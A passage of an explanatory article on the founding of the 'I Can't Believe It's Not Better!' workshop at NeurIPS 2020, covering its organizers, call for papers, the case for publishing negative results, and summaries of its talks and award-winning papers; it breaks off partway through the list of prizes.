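# The founding of the "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB) workshop at NeurIPS 2020

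## Who founded the workshop, and why did it start among probabilistic modellers?

"I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" (ICBINB) was a one-day workshop about machine learning ideas that seemed good in theory but failed in practice. Its subtitle was "Bridging the gap between theory and empiricism in probabilistic machine learning". It took place online on 12 December 2020 as part of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and was the first of a series. Four researchers organized it with help from four senior advisers.

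The workshop's name plays on I Can't Believe It's Not Butter!, an American margarine that went on sale to the public in 1981. The researchers turned a name about a surprisingly good substitute into one about good ideas that do surprisingly badly. On the site of the I Can't Believe It's Not Better! Workshop (2020), the organizers described an experience they expected every colleague to recognize, in which an elegant idea supported by the literature does not work when implemented, even after searching for bugs and rechecking the derivations.

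Researchers propose and run the NeurIPS workshops, which take place alongside the main conference and each have a single theme. Most themes on the 2020 list in NeurIPS's *Workshops*, such as climate change, meta-learning and quantum tensor networks, are methods or applications. ICBINB's theme was instead a kind of outcome, the negative result, in which a method or idea does not do what theory, intuition or earlier work had led people to expect.

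In probabilistic machine learning, researchers state their assumptions as a probability model and use that model to draw conclusions from data. The central tool is Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior distribution over the unknown quantities and updates it with data to get a posterior distribution. *Edward* (2016), a paper on a software library for such models, gives the example of a child who flips a coin ten times and gets two heads. If the child starts out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, the posterior for the probability of heads has a mean of 0.25, with about a 3% chance that the coin favours heads. The answer is a distribution over possible biases, and it depends on assumptions stated at the start, such as that the flips are independent and the bias never changes.

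### The organizers and their advisers

The organizers, with the affiliations they gave in 2020, were Jessica Zosa Forde (Brown University), Francisco Ruiz (DeepMind), Melanie F. Pradier (Harvard University) and Aaron Schein (Columbia University). The advisory board consisted of Finale Doshi-Velez (Harvard), Isabel Valera (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), David Blei (Columbia) and Hanna Wallach (Microsoft Research).

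Three of the four organizers had trained under someone on the board. According to Schein's CV, Wallach supervised his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which he finished in 2019, and Blei was one of two mentors for his subsequent fellowship at Columbia. Schein, Blei and Wallach had been writing papers together since 2014. Schein had also co-organized NeurIPS workshops on Bayesian nonparametrics (models whose complexity can grow with the data) in 2015 and 2016. Ruiz was a postdoc with Blei at Columbia and Zoubin Ghahramani at Cambridge, according to his University of Cambridge profile, *Francisco J. R. Ruiz*. Columbia University's *Current Students & Postdocs* lists both Ruiz and Schein among the alumni of Blei's group.

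Pradier did a doctorate on Bayesian nonparametric models in Spain and then a postdoc advised by Doshi-Velez, according to *Melanie Fernandez Pradier*. Pradier moved to Microsoft Research in Cambridge in November 2020, so the Harvard affiliation on the workshop site was a few weeks out of date when the workshop took place. Doshi-Velez's group, the Data to Actionable Knowledge Lab, lists among its research questions how to build models and inference techniques that "will behave in expected and desired ways", which is close to ICBINB's subject. Valera's link to the others is looser. The machine learning group at the University of Cambridge lists Valera, Doshi-Velez and Ruiz as past members, but doesn't show whether they were there at the same time.

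Forde had a different background. On her website, she describes doctoral work at Brown on the empirical study of deep learning, and before that a job maintaining open-source software at Project Jupyter, including tools that let other people rerun a researcher's code. She also had some experience with Bayesian methods, as O'Reilly Media's *Jessica Forde* (2018) mentions earlier work on datamicroscopes, a library for Bayesian nonparametrics. But none of the advisers is recorded as her supervisor, and her main connection to the workshop's theme seems to have been reproducibility.

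It is unclear who first had the idea, or when, and none of the eight appears to have published an account of it. The closest source is an interview with Schein by Martineau (2022), in *Can Texting a Friend Get More People to Vote?*, which covers only the motive. Schein said that machine learning had become "increasingly metricized and competitive", with rewards for beating baselines rather than for understanding principles, and that the workshops were meant to promote negative results and reveal gaps between theory and practice.

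### Earlier efforts at reform

That complaint was familiar by 2020. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt accused their field of presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify which part of a new method produced its gains, using mathematics to impress, and using technical words loosely. The second problem is closest to ICBINB's concern, because a researcher who does not know why one method works will struggle to explain why a similar one fails.

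NeurIPS responded in 2019 with a reproducibility programme consisting of a policy encouraging authors to submit code, a checklist for papers, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce published results. Forde lists herself as a co-organizer of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. She also co-organized the Retrospectives workshop at NeurIPS 2019, where researchers wrote about the shortcomings of their own past papers. In one example on the ML Retrospectives site, an author admits that a method did poorly on a standard image dataset and that the paper therefore left the test out. A successor workshop, ML Retrospectives' *ML-RSA @NeurIPS 2020* (2020), took place the day before ICBINB, and Forde was again among the organizers.

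In *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, Forde and Paganini (2019) used a case study from physics to argue that machine learning researchers should state explicit hypotheses, test them and estimate uncertainty, so that they learn about causes as well as effects. ICBINB's request that authors "hypothesize" why a good idea fails fits that approach well.

ICBINB was also not the first NeurIPS workshop to ask for negative results. Sagun, Gulcehre and colleagues (2020) reported in *Post-Workshop Report on Science meets Engineering in Deep Learning* that their call for a 2019 workshop listed negative results as one of three optional kinds of submission, because such work is hard to get accepted elsewhere. Doshi-Velez was on that workshop's panel, which Lipton moderated. The evidence shows only that the same people took part in these efforts, and no organizer seems to have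 credited any of the earlier ones with prompting ICBINB.

### The case for a probabilistic workshop

These earlier efforts addressed machine learning, or deep learning, as a whole, while ICBINB focused on probabilistic machine learning. In the abstract for the conference programme, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!*, Forde, Ruiz and colleagues (2020) wrote that focusing on a single community would gather experts "that speak the same language". Elsewhere on the workshop site, they predicted that this shared language and expertise would make exchanges between participants "more targeted and fruitful". They also argued in the abstract that probabilistic machine learning separates modelling assumptions, inference and model checking into distinct phases, which makes disappointing results easier to criticize.

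The point about language would apply to almost any specialist group, and a simpler explanation, that the organizers belonged to this community themselves, fits the facts equally well. Three of the six invited speakers (Andrew Gelman at Columbia, Weiwei Pan at Harvard and Danielle Belgrave at Microsoft Research) worked at the same institution as an organizer. The point about separate phases is more interesting because it is a testable claim about the method itself.

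The organizers cited a reference for that claim, but the NeurIPS record reproduces only its number, 2. The most likely candidate is *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat* (Blei, 2014), a survey by one of the advisers. It presents data analysis as a cycle of building a model, using it to analyse data, assessing where it succeeds and fails, and revising it. The survey's content matches the claim and Blei was on the board, but nothing confirms that this is the paper the organizers cited.

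Blei named the cycle "Box's loop" after the statistician George Box, who in 1980 had proposed alternating between criticizing and improving a model. *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (2024) gives the steps in notation. The modeller writes down a joint distribution p(x, z | η), where x is the observed data, z the hidden quantities and η anything held fixed, and then infers the posterior p(z | x). Modellers often criticize the result with a posterior predictive check, simulating new data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data.

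One attraction of this arrangement is that a researcher can hold two parts fixed and vary the third. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) took a similar approach when comparing its system with an automated version of Box's loop. Both used the same model generator and numerical fitter, so neither part could account for a difference in results. Neural networks are harder to separate into parts this way because the training algorithm influences which of many equally good fits the network reaches.

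### Where errors hide

An invented example shows where the argument works and where it fails. A biologist measures a very large number of fish from a lake, unaware that it holds two species in equal numbers. Lengths in each species follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, centred on 18 cm for one species and 22 cm for the other.

*Model.* The biologist starts with the simplest mixture, a single bell curve with unknown mean and variance.

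*Inference.* With so much data the posterior closes in on a mean of 20 cm and a variance of 5: 1 from the spread within each species, plus 4 from the 2 cm that separates each species from the overall mean. The standard deviation is then about 2.24 cm. Nothing in this narrow, confident posterior hints at trouble. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) cites Box among those who held that the posterior alone cannot reveal a lack of fit, and who therefore recommended checking predictions. (The paper itself proposes a rescaled version of the posterior that does carry some of this information.)

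The biologist checks the model against the data. The fitted curve predicts that about 35% of fish measure between 19 and 21 cm, but only about 16% of fish in the lake do. The biologist sees this dip in the middle of the data, suspects there are two groups of fish, and adds a second bell curve.

So far the loop has worked as the organizers hoped, but partly by luck, because a badly chosen check can miss a modelling error. A biologist who had compared only the mean and standard deviation of real and simulated fish would have found perfect agreement.

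An error in inference can also look like an error in the model. Suppose the biologist fits the correct model, with two curves, using expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm that alternates between dividing the fish among the curves and re-estimating each curve from its share. If the two curves start out identical, the algorithm assigns half of every fish to each, gives both the same new mean and variance, and ends with two copies of the old curve. The predictive check then returns the same 35% against 16%, and the biologist may well conclude that two groups are too few and try three. The check tests the model and the inference together, so a bad result can come from either.

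This seems to be the main weakness in the organizers' argument, and practitioners have a reasonable answer to it. *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan* (2020) divides the criticism step into three: troubleshooting the model before fitting it, then criticizing the inference, and criticizing the fitted model only once the inference looks reliable. Restarting the algorithm from random positions would have exposed the biologist's problem at once. On this view, the separate phases do help locate a failure, provided each has its own test and the tests are run in the right order.

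Faulty data are harder to isolate. For example, a lake might hold one species of fish, with a mean length of 20 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm, and a clerk might record 5% of the lengths 10 cm too long. A single bell curve fitted to these records has a mean of 20.5 cm and a standard deviation of about 2.4 cm. It predicts that 32% of fish are between 19 and 21 cm long, but 65% of the records fall in that range. The largest visible discrepancy is therefore among the fish whose lengths the clerk recorded correctly. *Bayesian data selection* (2021) explains that, in general, a model that is wrong in one part can distort its parameter estimates so much that checks show a mismatch everywhere. The paper proposes replacing the suspect part with a flexible background model and seeing whether the rest then fits.

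A check can also pass while the conclusion is wrong. The lengths of real fish do not follow exact bell curves. In work that Forde and colleagues put on the workshop programme, Diana Cai proved that if the assumed shape of the groups is even slightly off, the posterior probability of any particular finite number of groups shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The model keeps adding curves to fit small irregularities. Each added curve improves the match to the overall spread of lengths, so a check on that spread looks better while the estimate the biologist wants, the number of species, gets worse.

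Two other abstracts, in the I Can't Believe It's Not Better! Workshop's *Invited Talks*, support the same point. One contributed talk compared two finite approximations for models with infinitely many components. In theory, one had the better worst case, but on real images and text the error from approximate inference outweighed the difference and the two performed similarly. Gelman's complaint was more basic: "We can't fit the models we want to fit because it takes too long". If the available computation limits which assumptions a modeller can make, the modelling phase was never fully separate from the inference phase. The organizers kept the division anyway to guide contributors, asking on the workshop site for anomalies in data, modelling, inference or validation.

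## What did the call for papers ask for, and how were submissions judged?

The organizers hoped the workshop would make research more transparent and rigorous, save people from repeating failed attempts, and open new research directions by identifying unexpected behaviour. They wrote on the workshop's mission page that researchers already share a good deal about what fails, but in private. Their example was an author who advises a colleague against one variant of the author's own method because a parameter is so hard to tune, advice that someone with only the published paper never hears.

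The organizers put part of the blame on how researchers write papers. They wrote that selling a result had become so important that authors gave less space to limitations, and that salesmanship sometimes counted for as much as content. They also thought papers had grown too big for authors to realistically do enough testing, such as checking how sensitive a result is to each setting. In their view, pressure to publish fast lowered quality further, and the incentives behind it affected researchers' mental health. They wanted "modular science", built from smaller but rigorous pieces. They gave no figures for these complaints, though later studies have supplied some.

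### The tracks and the rules

In the call for papers, the organizers of the I Can't Believe It's Not Better! Workshop explained what they meant by each of the four kinds of anomaly they wanted:

- Data: a peculiarity of a dataset that changes the outcome in an unexpected way.
- Modelling: assumptions that are too simple, or misspecified, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters matches the process that produced the data.
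- Inference: difficult situations in which the inference algorithm fails.
- Validation: evaluation metrics that measure the wrong thing or measure it badly.

In the fish example above, the clerk's recording errors would count as a data anomaly and the two identical curves as an inference failure.

Authors could choose between two tracks. The one named "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" was for new approaches that had failed unexpectedly. Authors had to describe their analysis clearly, critique their own method and show rigorous results. The organizers also encouraged ablation studies, in which a researcher removes or replaces one component of a method at a time to see which is responsible for its performance. They preferred papers that explained the failure, but would accept one that didn't if the authors showed why the result would interest others.

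The "Questioning default practices" track was for papers about problems with things the field takes for granted, such as a questionable metric, an unsuitable dataset, a flawed intuition or an old baseline (a method that researchers use for comparison). Ideally, these papers would also suggest a fix or a direction for further research.

Findings of this kind can easily go unpublished. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, including Forde, describe an example in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025). A team claimed that its new training algorithm beat the standard one, but another researcher found that the team had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher reported this only on Twitter, explaining that the field would not value a paper about it.

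Submissions followed the main conference's format and could run to eight pages plus an appendix of any length, though the organizers encouraged shorter ones. Review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. The organizers strongly encouraged authors to share code but did not require it. They moved the deadline from 14 to 16 October 2020 and promised decisions by 31 October, which left about two weeks for reviewing.

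Reviewers had five criteria:

- clarity of writing
- rigour and transparency in the scientific process
- vulnerability and honesty in discussion, particularly if the submission came from the original author
- quality of the discussion of limitations
- significance of new insights.

The organizers promised review guidelines that would reward understanding, transparency and reproducibility rather than performance. Reviewers could also nominate papers of exemplary rigour for Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), the series that later published a selection of the workshop's papers.

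The organizers asked reviewers to score "vulnerability", an unusual criterion, but did not define it. Presumably they wanted authors to be able to admit mistakes without losing marks. It is no longer a formal criterion in I Can't Believe It's Not Better's *reviewer guidelines* for 2025 and 2026, which both list rigour and transparency, novelty and significance, clarity, and fit with the workshop's theme. Both also set a limit of four pages, which is closer to the small papers the founders said they wanted than the founders' own limit of eight.

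### How missing failures distort a literature

A hypothetical example shows why publishing failures matters. Suppose 20 research groups independently test a useless idea, each with a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. The chance that none of them gets a false success is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. In that case, if the groups publish only successes, a reader will usually find one or two papers supporting the idea and none against it. If all 20 groups publish, the reader will see on average one success in 20 attempts, which is what chance alone would produce.

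*Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) disagrees, arguing that publication bias is "nothing more than type I error", the false positives that any science using statistical tests has to accept. That is correct about the individual groups in the example, none of which did anything wrong. But a reader who sees only the one success cannot tell whether 20 groups tried or just one, and publishing the failures would show which.

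In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) proposes measuring the distortion by the null result gap, which is the share of hypotheses in the literature reported as successful minus the share that are true or hold up when repeated. For psychology, Chauhan takes these shares to be about 92% and 36%, a gap of 0.56, and describes the estimate as good only to an order of magnitude. In the invented example the gap would be 1, the largest possible. Chauhan worries that AI systems that do research will learn from this literature and exaggerate its bias, perhaps by a factor of 2.18. Chauhan got this factor by multiplying three numbers chosen after reading related studies, and nobody has measured it in a working system.

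The 5% in the example is low for machine learning, where many authors run no statistical test. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the papers on classifying images and 10% of those on outlining structures in images tested for statistical significance. The typical classification paper reported a gain of one percentage point in accuracy on 500 test images, a difference of five images. The researchers estimated that 86% of the classification papers had more than a 5% chance of being wrong about which method was better. They had to use other datasets to estimate how closely competing methods agree, but the result held across a range of assumptions.

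These numbers support only half of the argument, that weak successes get published. The best evidence for the other half, that failures go unreported, is probably in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024). It reviewed 82 papers comparing the speed of machine learning with that of standard numerical methods for solving equations of fluid flow. Machine learning was faster in 76 and slower in four. Of those 76 papers, 60 relied on an unfair comparison, for example with a standard method run at much higher accuracy than was needed to match the new one.

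McGreivy and Hakim then looked at 60 papers that used a technique widely known to be slower than standard methods on these problems. Only 8% mentioned relative speed in the abstract, and only 12% mentioned it anywhere. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard methods, 80% mentioned it in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of biased reporting, but they don't call it proof. The evidence concerns unfavourable comparisons left out of published papers, and the number of projects that never became papers remains unknown.

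*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a more direct comparison from psychology. Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 96% of 152 ordinary papers, but in only 44% of 71 registered reports, a format that guarantees publication whatever the outcome. Some of the difference may arise because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, but it seems too large for that to explain all of it.

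### A later statement of the case

Four years after the workshop, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argued for publishing negative results in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*. They argue that predictive performance is a noisy measure of a paper's worth and that rewarding it pushes researchers towards safe projects. They also argue that groups waste money and computing time on ideas others have already tried and dropped. They say that some of their own papers were rejected for uncompetitive results. They call ICBINB a promising first step, but think one workshop a year is too little for the whole field.

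Karl and colleagues distinguish new methods that fail to beat existing ones from existing methods that do worse than expected, a division close to ICBINB's two tracks. Their best examples of useful negative results all concern existing methods. In 1994, for instance, Bengio and colleagues analysed why the training signal fades in recurrent neural networks, which process sequences, and in 1997 other researchers designed a new kind of network to fix the problem. Karl and colleagues acknowledge that papers like this are already easier to publish. They support publishing failed new methods, the more unusual part of ICBINB's call, mostly by arguing that it would prevent wasted effort, but they do not estimate how much.

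### When a failure proves little

The main objection to negative results is that an idea may fail because of a bug, poor tuning or a weak test, so the failure is only weak evidence against the idea. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results have the same weakness, since a small gain may depend on one lucky setting or a favorable choice of dataset. They conclude that both kinds of result need careful experiments and good reviewing.

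This reply is only partly convincing. One working setting is enough to show that a method can work, but showing that it cannot requires testing all the reasonable settings. Suppose, as another invented example, that a good method works with only one in 50 of the settings a researcher might try. A researcher who tries 20 at random has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of missing every one that works, and would need about 149 tries to cut that chance to 5%. An honest and fairly diligent author could therefore easily report that a good method fails.

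Small test sets cause a similar problem. Karl and colleagues define a negative result as a failure to reject the hypothesis that the new method is no better than existing ones. By that definition, a test set too small to detect an improvement will produce negative results whether or not the method is better. Christodoulou and colleagues calculated that confirming a one-point gain in accuracy would take at least eight times the usual 500 images. So a paper reporting no gain on 500 images is about as uninformative as one reporting a small gain.

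ICBINB's requirements partly answer the objection. Ablations can locate a fault. If a method starts working when its author replaces a fast approximate algorithm with a slow exact one, the approximation probably caused the failure. Self-critique gives readers a list of possible causes, and rigorous results, if that includes repeated runs, make bad luck a less likely explanation. But ablations and repeated runs won't reveal a bug in code that every version of the method shares, and authors can only criticize the weaknesses they have thought of. Shared code would let other people look for the bug, but sharing was optional, and a reviewer with two weeks was unlikely to find it anyway.

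Criticism of other people's methods carries the same risk. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a team that disputed a claim that an image classifier could resist deliberate attempts to fool it. The critics later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their conclusions. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest inviting the original authors to help review such papers, a safeguard that ICBINB's call did not include.

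Under more recent proposals, negative results would need more evidence. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) recommends judging a negative result partly by whether it is reproducible and whether its authors have examined plausible alternative explanations. Lee distinguishes failures of method, sound experiments with a negative outcome, and cases where nobody can tell which occurred. Lee also warns that a large number of low-effort failure reports could be worse than the current lack of reporting. ICBINB did not insist on an explanation, so its track for new methods was open to cases in Lee's third category.

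The main NeurIPS conference has since set a stricter standard for negative results. In 2026 it introduced a "Negative Results" label for submissions, and its reviewing guidelines require deeper analysis than a report that an experiment fell short of expectations (NeurIPS, 2026). The result must also be surprising and change how people understand an important question, although authors need not offer a fix. NeurIPS (2026) gave as examples a proof that certain standards of fairness cannot all hold at once, and a study showing that classical theory cannot explain why neural networks perform well on new data. Neither example is about a promising new method that failed. A rule like this keeps out most results caused by bugs or poor tuning, but it would also keep out the warning about a hard-to-tune parameter that ICBINB's organizers wanted someone to write down.

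## What failures did the speakers and papers report on 12 December 2020?

The workshop ran from 12:45 to 22:45 GMT. Forde and colleagues scheduled six invited talks of 30 minutes, six contributed talks of 15 minutes and twelve spotlights of three minutes. The workshop's list of papers, *Accepted* (2020), has 34 entries, each with a poster number. The two poster sessions took place in Gather Town, an online venue where people move around a map and talk to whoever is nearby.

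Late in the day, participants could join one of five half-hour breakouts, each on a different step of modelling. The organizers called them "Crazy data" (moderated by Stephanie Hyland), "Tricky priors" (Roger Grosse), "Muddled models" (Isabel Valera), "Bumpy inference" (Weiwei Pan) and "Off metrics" (Tamara Broderick). These correspond to the four kinds of anomaly in the call for papers, with modelling split in two. Wallach then moderated the closing panel. *Panel & Closing* (Broderick, Dinh and colleagues, 2020) lists the panel's members as Broderick, Laurent Dinh, Neil Lawrence, Kristian Lum and Sinead Williamson.

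### The invited talks

Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam spoke about an abandoned project called LIAR, short for Learning with Interval Arithmetic Regularization. It aimed to make neural networks robust to the rounding errors caused by quantization, which stores a network's numbers at low precision. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain it. For example, if a weight lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and its input between 2.9 and 3.1, their product must lie between 5.51 and 6.51. Welling's group planned to train a full-precision network with intervals as wide as the rounding errors, and to penalize it whenever the interval around its output grew too wide. They hoped the network would then give nearly the same answers after quantization.

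In the abstract on the workshop's site, Welling promised to reconstruct how LIAR ended up "on the scrap pile" but did not give the reason. One possible cause is that interval arithmetic treats repeated uses of a number as unrelated. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, then x − x is 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. In a deep network, where each layer uses the outputs of the one before, such overestimates can build up until the final interval is too wide to be informative.

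Michael Hughes of Tufts University discussed models that explain data through hidden quantities, such as the topics of a document. The standard method for making these models also predict a label is to treat the label as one more observed variable and fit the model to features and labels jointly. Hughes found that this barely improved on the naive baseline of fitting the model without labels and then training a predictor on the hidden quantities.

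The joint objective is log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x), where x is the features and y the label, so the first term dominates if x contains thousands of words. Hughes reported that giving the label more weight does not properly solve the problem, and suggested that the cause was misspecification. If the model were correct, fitting it jointly to enough data would also give the right predictions. A wrong model has to trade one kind of error against another, and the joint objective rewards predicting features from labels, which nobody needs. Extra weight on the label also doesn't correct for the model using the label to infer the hidden quantities in training but having to infer them without it in use. Hughes's alternative, prediction-constrained training, gives priority to predicting labels from features while still seeking a reasonable model of the features.

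Danielle Belgrave, whom the organizers had announced as a speaker, almost certainly gave a talk. One copy of the schedule on the NeurIPS site omits Belgrave, but two others list the talk at 13:30 GMT, and NeurIPS gave it its own page with a section for video. According to *Machine Learning for Personalised Healthcare* (Belgrave, 2020), the talk was about using probabilistic models to find subgroups of patients who might need different treatments, and about the gap between that ideal and reality.

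In *It Doesn't Work, But The Alternative Is Even Worse*, Gelman described attempts, with mixed success, to speed up model fitting by splitting the data or the parameters into parts. Grosse asked why so few people train neural networks with second-order optimization, which uses the curvature of the error surface as well as its slope. He discussed the difficulty of implementing it, side effects of ordinary gradient descent, and noise in the gradients. Pan examined the strengths and limits of deep Bayesian models meant to measure their own uncertainty, and of the metrics researchers use to judge them.

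### Anomaly detection with a perfect model

People who deploy a model in medicine or driving want it to flag inputs unlike its training data. A natural method is to learn the probability density of the training data and flag any point where the density is low, but this can fail badly. Density models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had failed to flag photographs of house numbers. Some researchers blamed inaccurate density models, and others the odd geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argued in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the problem would remain with a perfect model, even in one dimension.

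They start from a principle. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the verdict on an object should not depend on how someone chose to record it, as long as the record keeps all the information. Density violates this principle. If an invertible function f converts a measurement x to new units, the density in one dimension becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |f′(x)|

where |f′(x)| is the amount by which f stretches the line near x. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it.

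For example, suppose a measurement between 0 and 1 has a density of 1.8 on the first half of the range and 0.2 on the second, so 90% of the data fall in the first half. A reversible conversion then stretches the first half by a factor of 9 and shrinks the second by the same factor. The first half is now 4.5 units long with a density of 0.2, and the second is about 0.056 units long with a density of 1.8. Reversing the conversion recovers every original value, but a detector that flags densities below 1 would flag the rare 10% of the data in the old units and the common 90% in the new ones.

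Le Lan and Dinh proved that a similar trick can produce any ranking. If the density p is strictly positive and s is any continuous score that stays above some positive number, stretching one coordinate by p/s makes the density at every point equal to s. In the example, p/s is 1.8/0.2 = 9 on the first half and 1/9 on the second. They warn that a bad actor could use this to manipulate a detector without modifying the model.

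Other researchers had proposed a typicality test, which flags points whose log density is far from the average. It works after the swap above, because the rare 10% still have an unusual density, though it is now unusually high. But the test fails under a different conversion, which stretches the first half by a factor of 1.8 and shrinks the second by a factor of 5. The density is then exactly 1 everywhere, so neither rule can distinguish any point from any other.

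Le Lan and Dinh proved that fixing the overall distribution, as many deep models do by mapping their data onto a standard bell curve, does not solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, some conversion will swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

They also built an image of 15,625 pixels to show the failure in ordinary colour values. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, spread evenly over a cube of colours 10 units on a side. About one in 1,000 is white and one in 10,000 is dark grey, and each of these two colours fills a cube one unit on a side. (The paper gives the share of white pixels as 1001^−3, apparently a misprint for 1/1001, which makes the calculation work.) The black cube has 1,000 times the volume of the white one, so black and white pixels have the same density. Both rules therefore accept the white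 pixels, which are obvious to the eye, and flag only the grey ones.

The remedy Le Lan and Dinh find most promising is to divide the density by a second, background density that describes where anomalies might fall. Any stretch changes both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. With a uniform background in the example, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2 before the conversion. Afterwards, the background density is 1/9 on the first half and 9 on the second, so the ratios are still 0.2 ÷ (1/9) = 1.8 and 1.8 ÷ 9 = 0.2. However, someone has to guess in advance what anomalies look like, which the original method was supposed to avoid.

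The proofs are convincing about guarantees, but they don't establish what went wrong with the house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that few people choose a representation in order to fool a detector, and they offer their account only as a potentially simpler explanation. They also cite a rival analysis, which assumes that ordinary and anomalous data never overlap and concludes that inaccurate models caused the failure. They reply that even slight noise in the images would make the two overlap. In a spotlight on the same puzzle, Ziyu Wang proposed a third explanation, that a model's typical outputs may lie outside its region of highest density, and reported success with a new test based on it.

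### Counting groups with the wrong shape

Biologists and others fit mixture models to find out how many cell types or populations their data contain. Earlier theory showed that the posterior converges to the true number if the assumed shape of each group is exactly right. In *Power Posteriors Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved that even the slightest error in the shape removes this guarantee, and that power posteriors, a popular fix, do not restore it.

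*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) gives the full two-step proof for ordinary posteriors. First, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on mixtures closer and closer to the true distribution. Second, the true distribution is not itself a finite mixture of the assumed shapes, so mixtures with at most k groups cannot get closer to it than some fixed distance. The posterior probability of k or fewer groups therefore goes to zero for every k. The proof requires that mixtures with enough groups can approximate the true distribution as closely as one likes, and that the prior gives such mixtures some weight. It also needs some regularity in the family of shapes, which bell curves have.

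In simulations, Cai and colleagues drew between 50 and 10,000 points from one or two groups and fitted mixtures of bell curves. The posterior settled on the right number of groups when each group followed a bell curve, but the estimate kept rising with more points when the groups followed the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The estimate also rose when only 1% of the points came from a Laplace distribution and the rest from two bell curves.

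They found the same pattern in gene activity from 3,008 mouse brain cells. With 100 cells, the posterior captured the accepted number of cell types, but as they added cells, it shifted to higher numbers. A laboratory with more data could therefore get a wrong answer where one with little data got the right one, and both might report their answers confidently. Setting a maximum number of groups in advance helps little, because the posterior then typically concentrates at the maximum.

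The popular repair is the power posterior, in which the modeller raises the likelihood to some power τ before combining it with the prior (McLatchie, 2025, *Predictive performance of power posteriors*). A power below 1 gives the data less weight, which seems sensible when the model is wrong. With τ = 0.1, a sample of 1,000 fish carries roughly the weight of 100. But a million fish still carry the weight of 100,000, so a fixed power only delays the problem. Cai and colleagues proved that the posterior diverges if the power is fixed, or if it changes with the data but approaches a constant above zero.

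The argument does not cover powers that shrink towards zero. For example, a biologist with n fish could set τ to 100/n, so that the sample always carries the weight of about 100 fish. But the answer would then depend on the choice of 100, which the data alone cannot justify. Cai and colleagues also allow that an ordinary posterior may still be useful for a finite sample if the researcher takes the size of the dataset into account.

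### Oversampling and bandits

In *Oversampling Tabular Data with Deep Generative Models*, Camino, State and Hammerschmidt (2020) tested deep generative models as a new way to correct unbalanced data. If 10 of 1,000 transactions are fraudulent, a classifier that labels every transaction legitimate is 99% accurate but detects no fraud. Practitioners therefore remove examples of the common class (undersampling) or add artificial examples of the rare one (oversampling). Deep generative models should be good at oversampling because they can learn to produce realistic examples.

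When Camino and colleagues ranked the methods, as is usual in this literature, the improvements across more than 160,000 experiments were statistically significant but often tiny in absolute terms. Tiny improvements can be significant if they are consistent. If one method beats another by 0.001 on each of 20 datasets, the chance of that happening by luck is about one in a million, but hardly any user would notice the difference. Much of the gain also came from undersampling, which doesn't require a generative model.

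Another write-up of the work, *Minority Class Oversampling for Tabular Data with Deep Generative Models* (2020), reports slightly better results for the new models. All of them beat the baselines on F1, a score that combines how many rare cases a classifier finds with how many of its detections are correct. The best baseline was simple random under- and oversampling, which is much easier to set up and faster to run. Whether the new models are worth the extra effort depends on how serious a missed case is, but for most users they probably aren't.

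Udari Madhushani and Naomi Leonard studied bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The standard Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) rule picks the option with the highest sum of estimated payoff and a bonus for uncertainty. Madhushani and Leonard concluded that agents using a natural extension of this rule do worse when they share information about the best option. This might happen because shared information shrinks that option's bonus. Suppose the best option has an estimated payoff of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.3, while a worse one has 0.5 and 0.35. The agent picks the best option, 0.9 against 0.85. If reports from other agents then cut its bonus to 0.1, the agent switches to the worse option.

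The regret bounds in the abstract of *It Doesn’t Get Better and Here’s Why* (Madhushani and Leonard, 2020) are weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests. For K agents over T rounds, the abstract gives a total regret (the payoff lost by not always choosing the best option) of O(K log T + K log K) if the agents share information about the best option only, and O(K log T) if they share nothing. Both are upper bounds, so the higher bound does not prove a larger loss. They also ignore constant factors, so they are of the same order whenever there are at least as many rounds as agents. Showing that sharing does harm would take a lower bound or a direct comparison, and the abstract contains neither.

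### The prizes and the fit with the call

The organizers of I Can't Believe It's Not Better gave two awards in each of three categories:

- Entropic Paper Awards, for a big surprise: Le Lan and Dinh on anomaly detection, and Madhushani and Leonard on bandits.
- Didactic Paper Awards, for explaining a problem well and narrowing it down: W. Ronny Huang and colleagues for "Understanding Generalization through Visualizations", and Cai and colleagues on mixtures.
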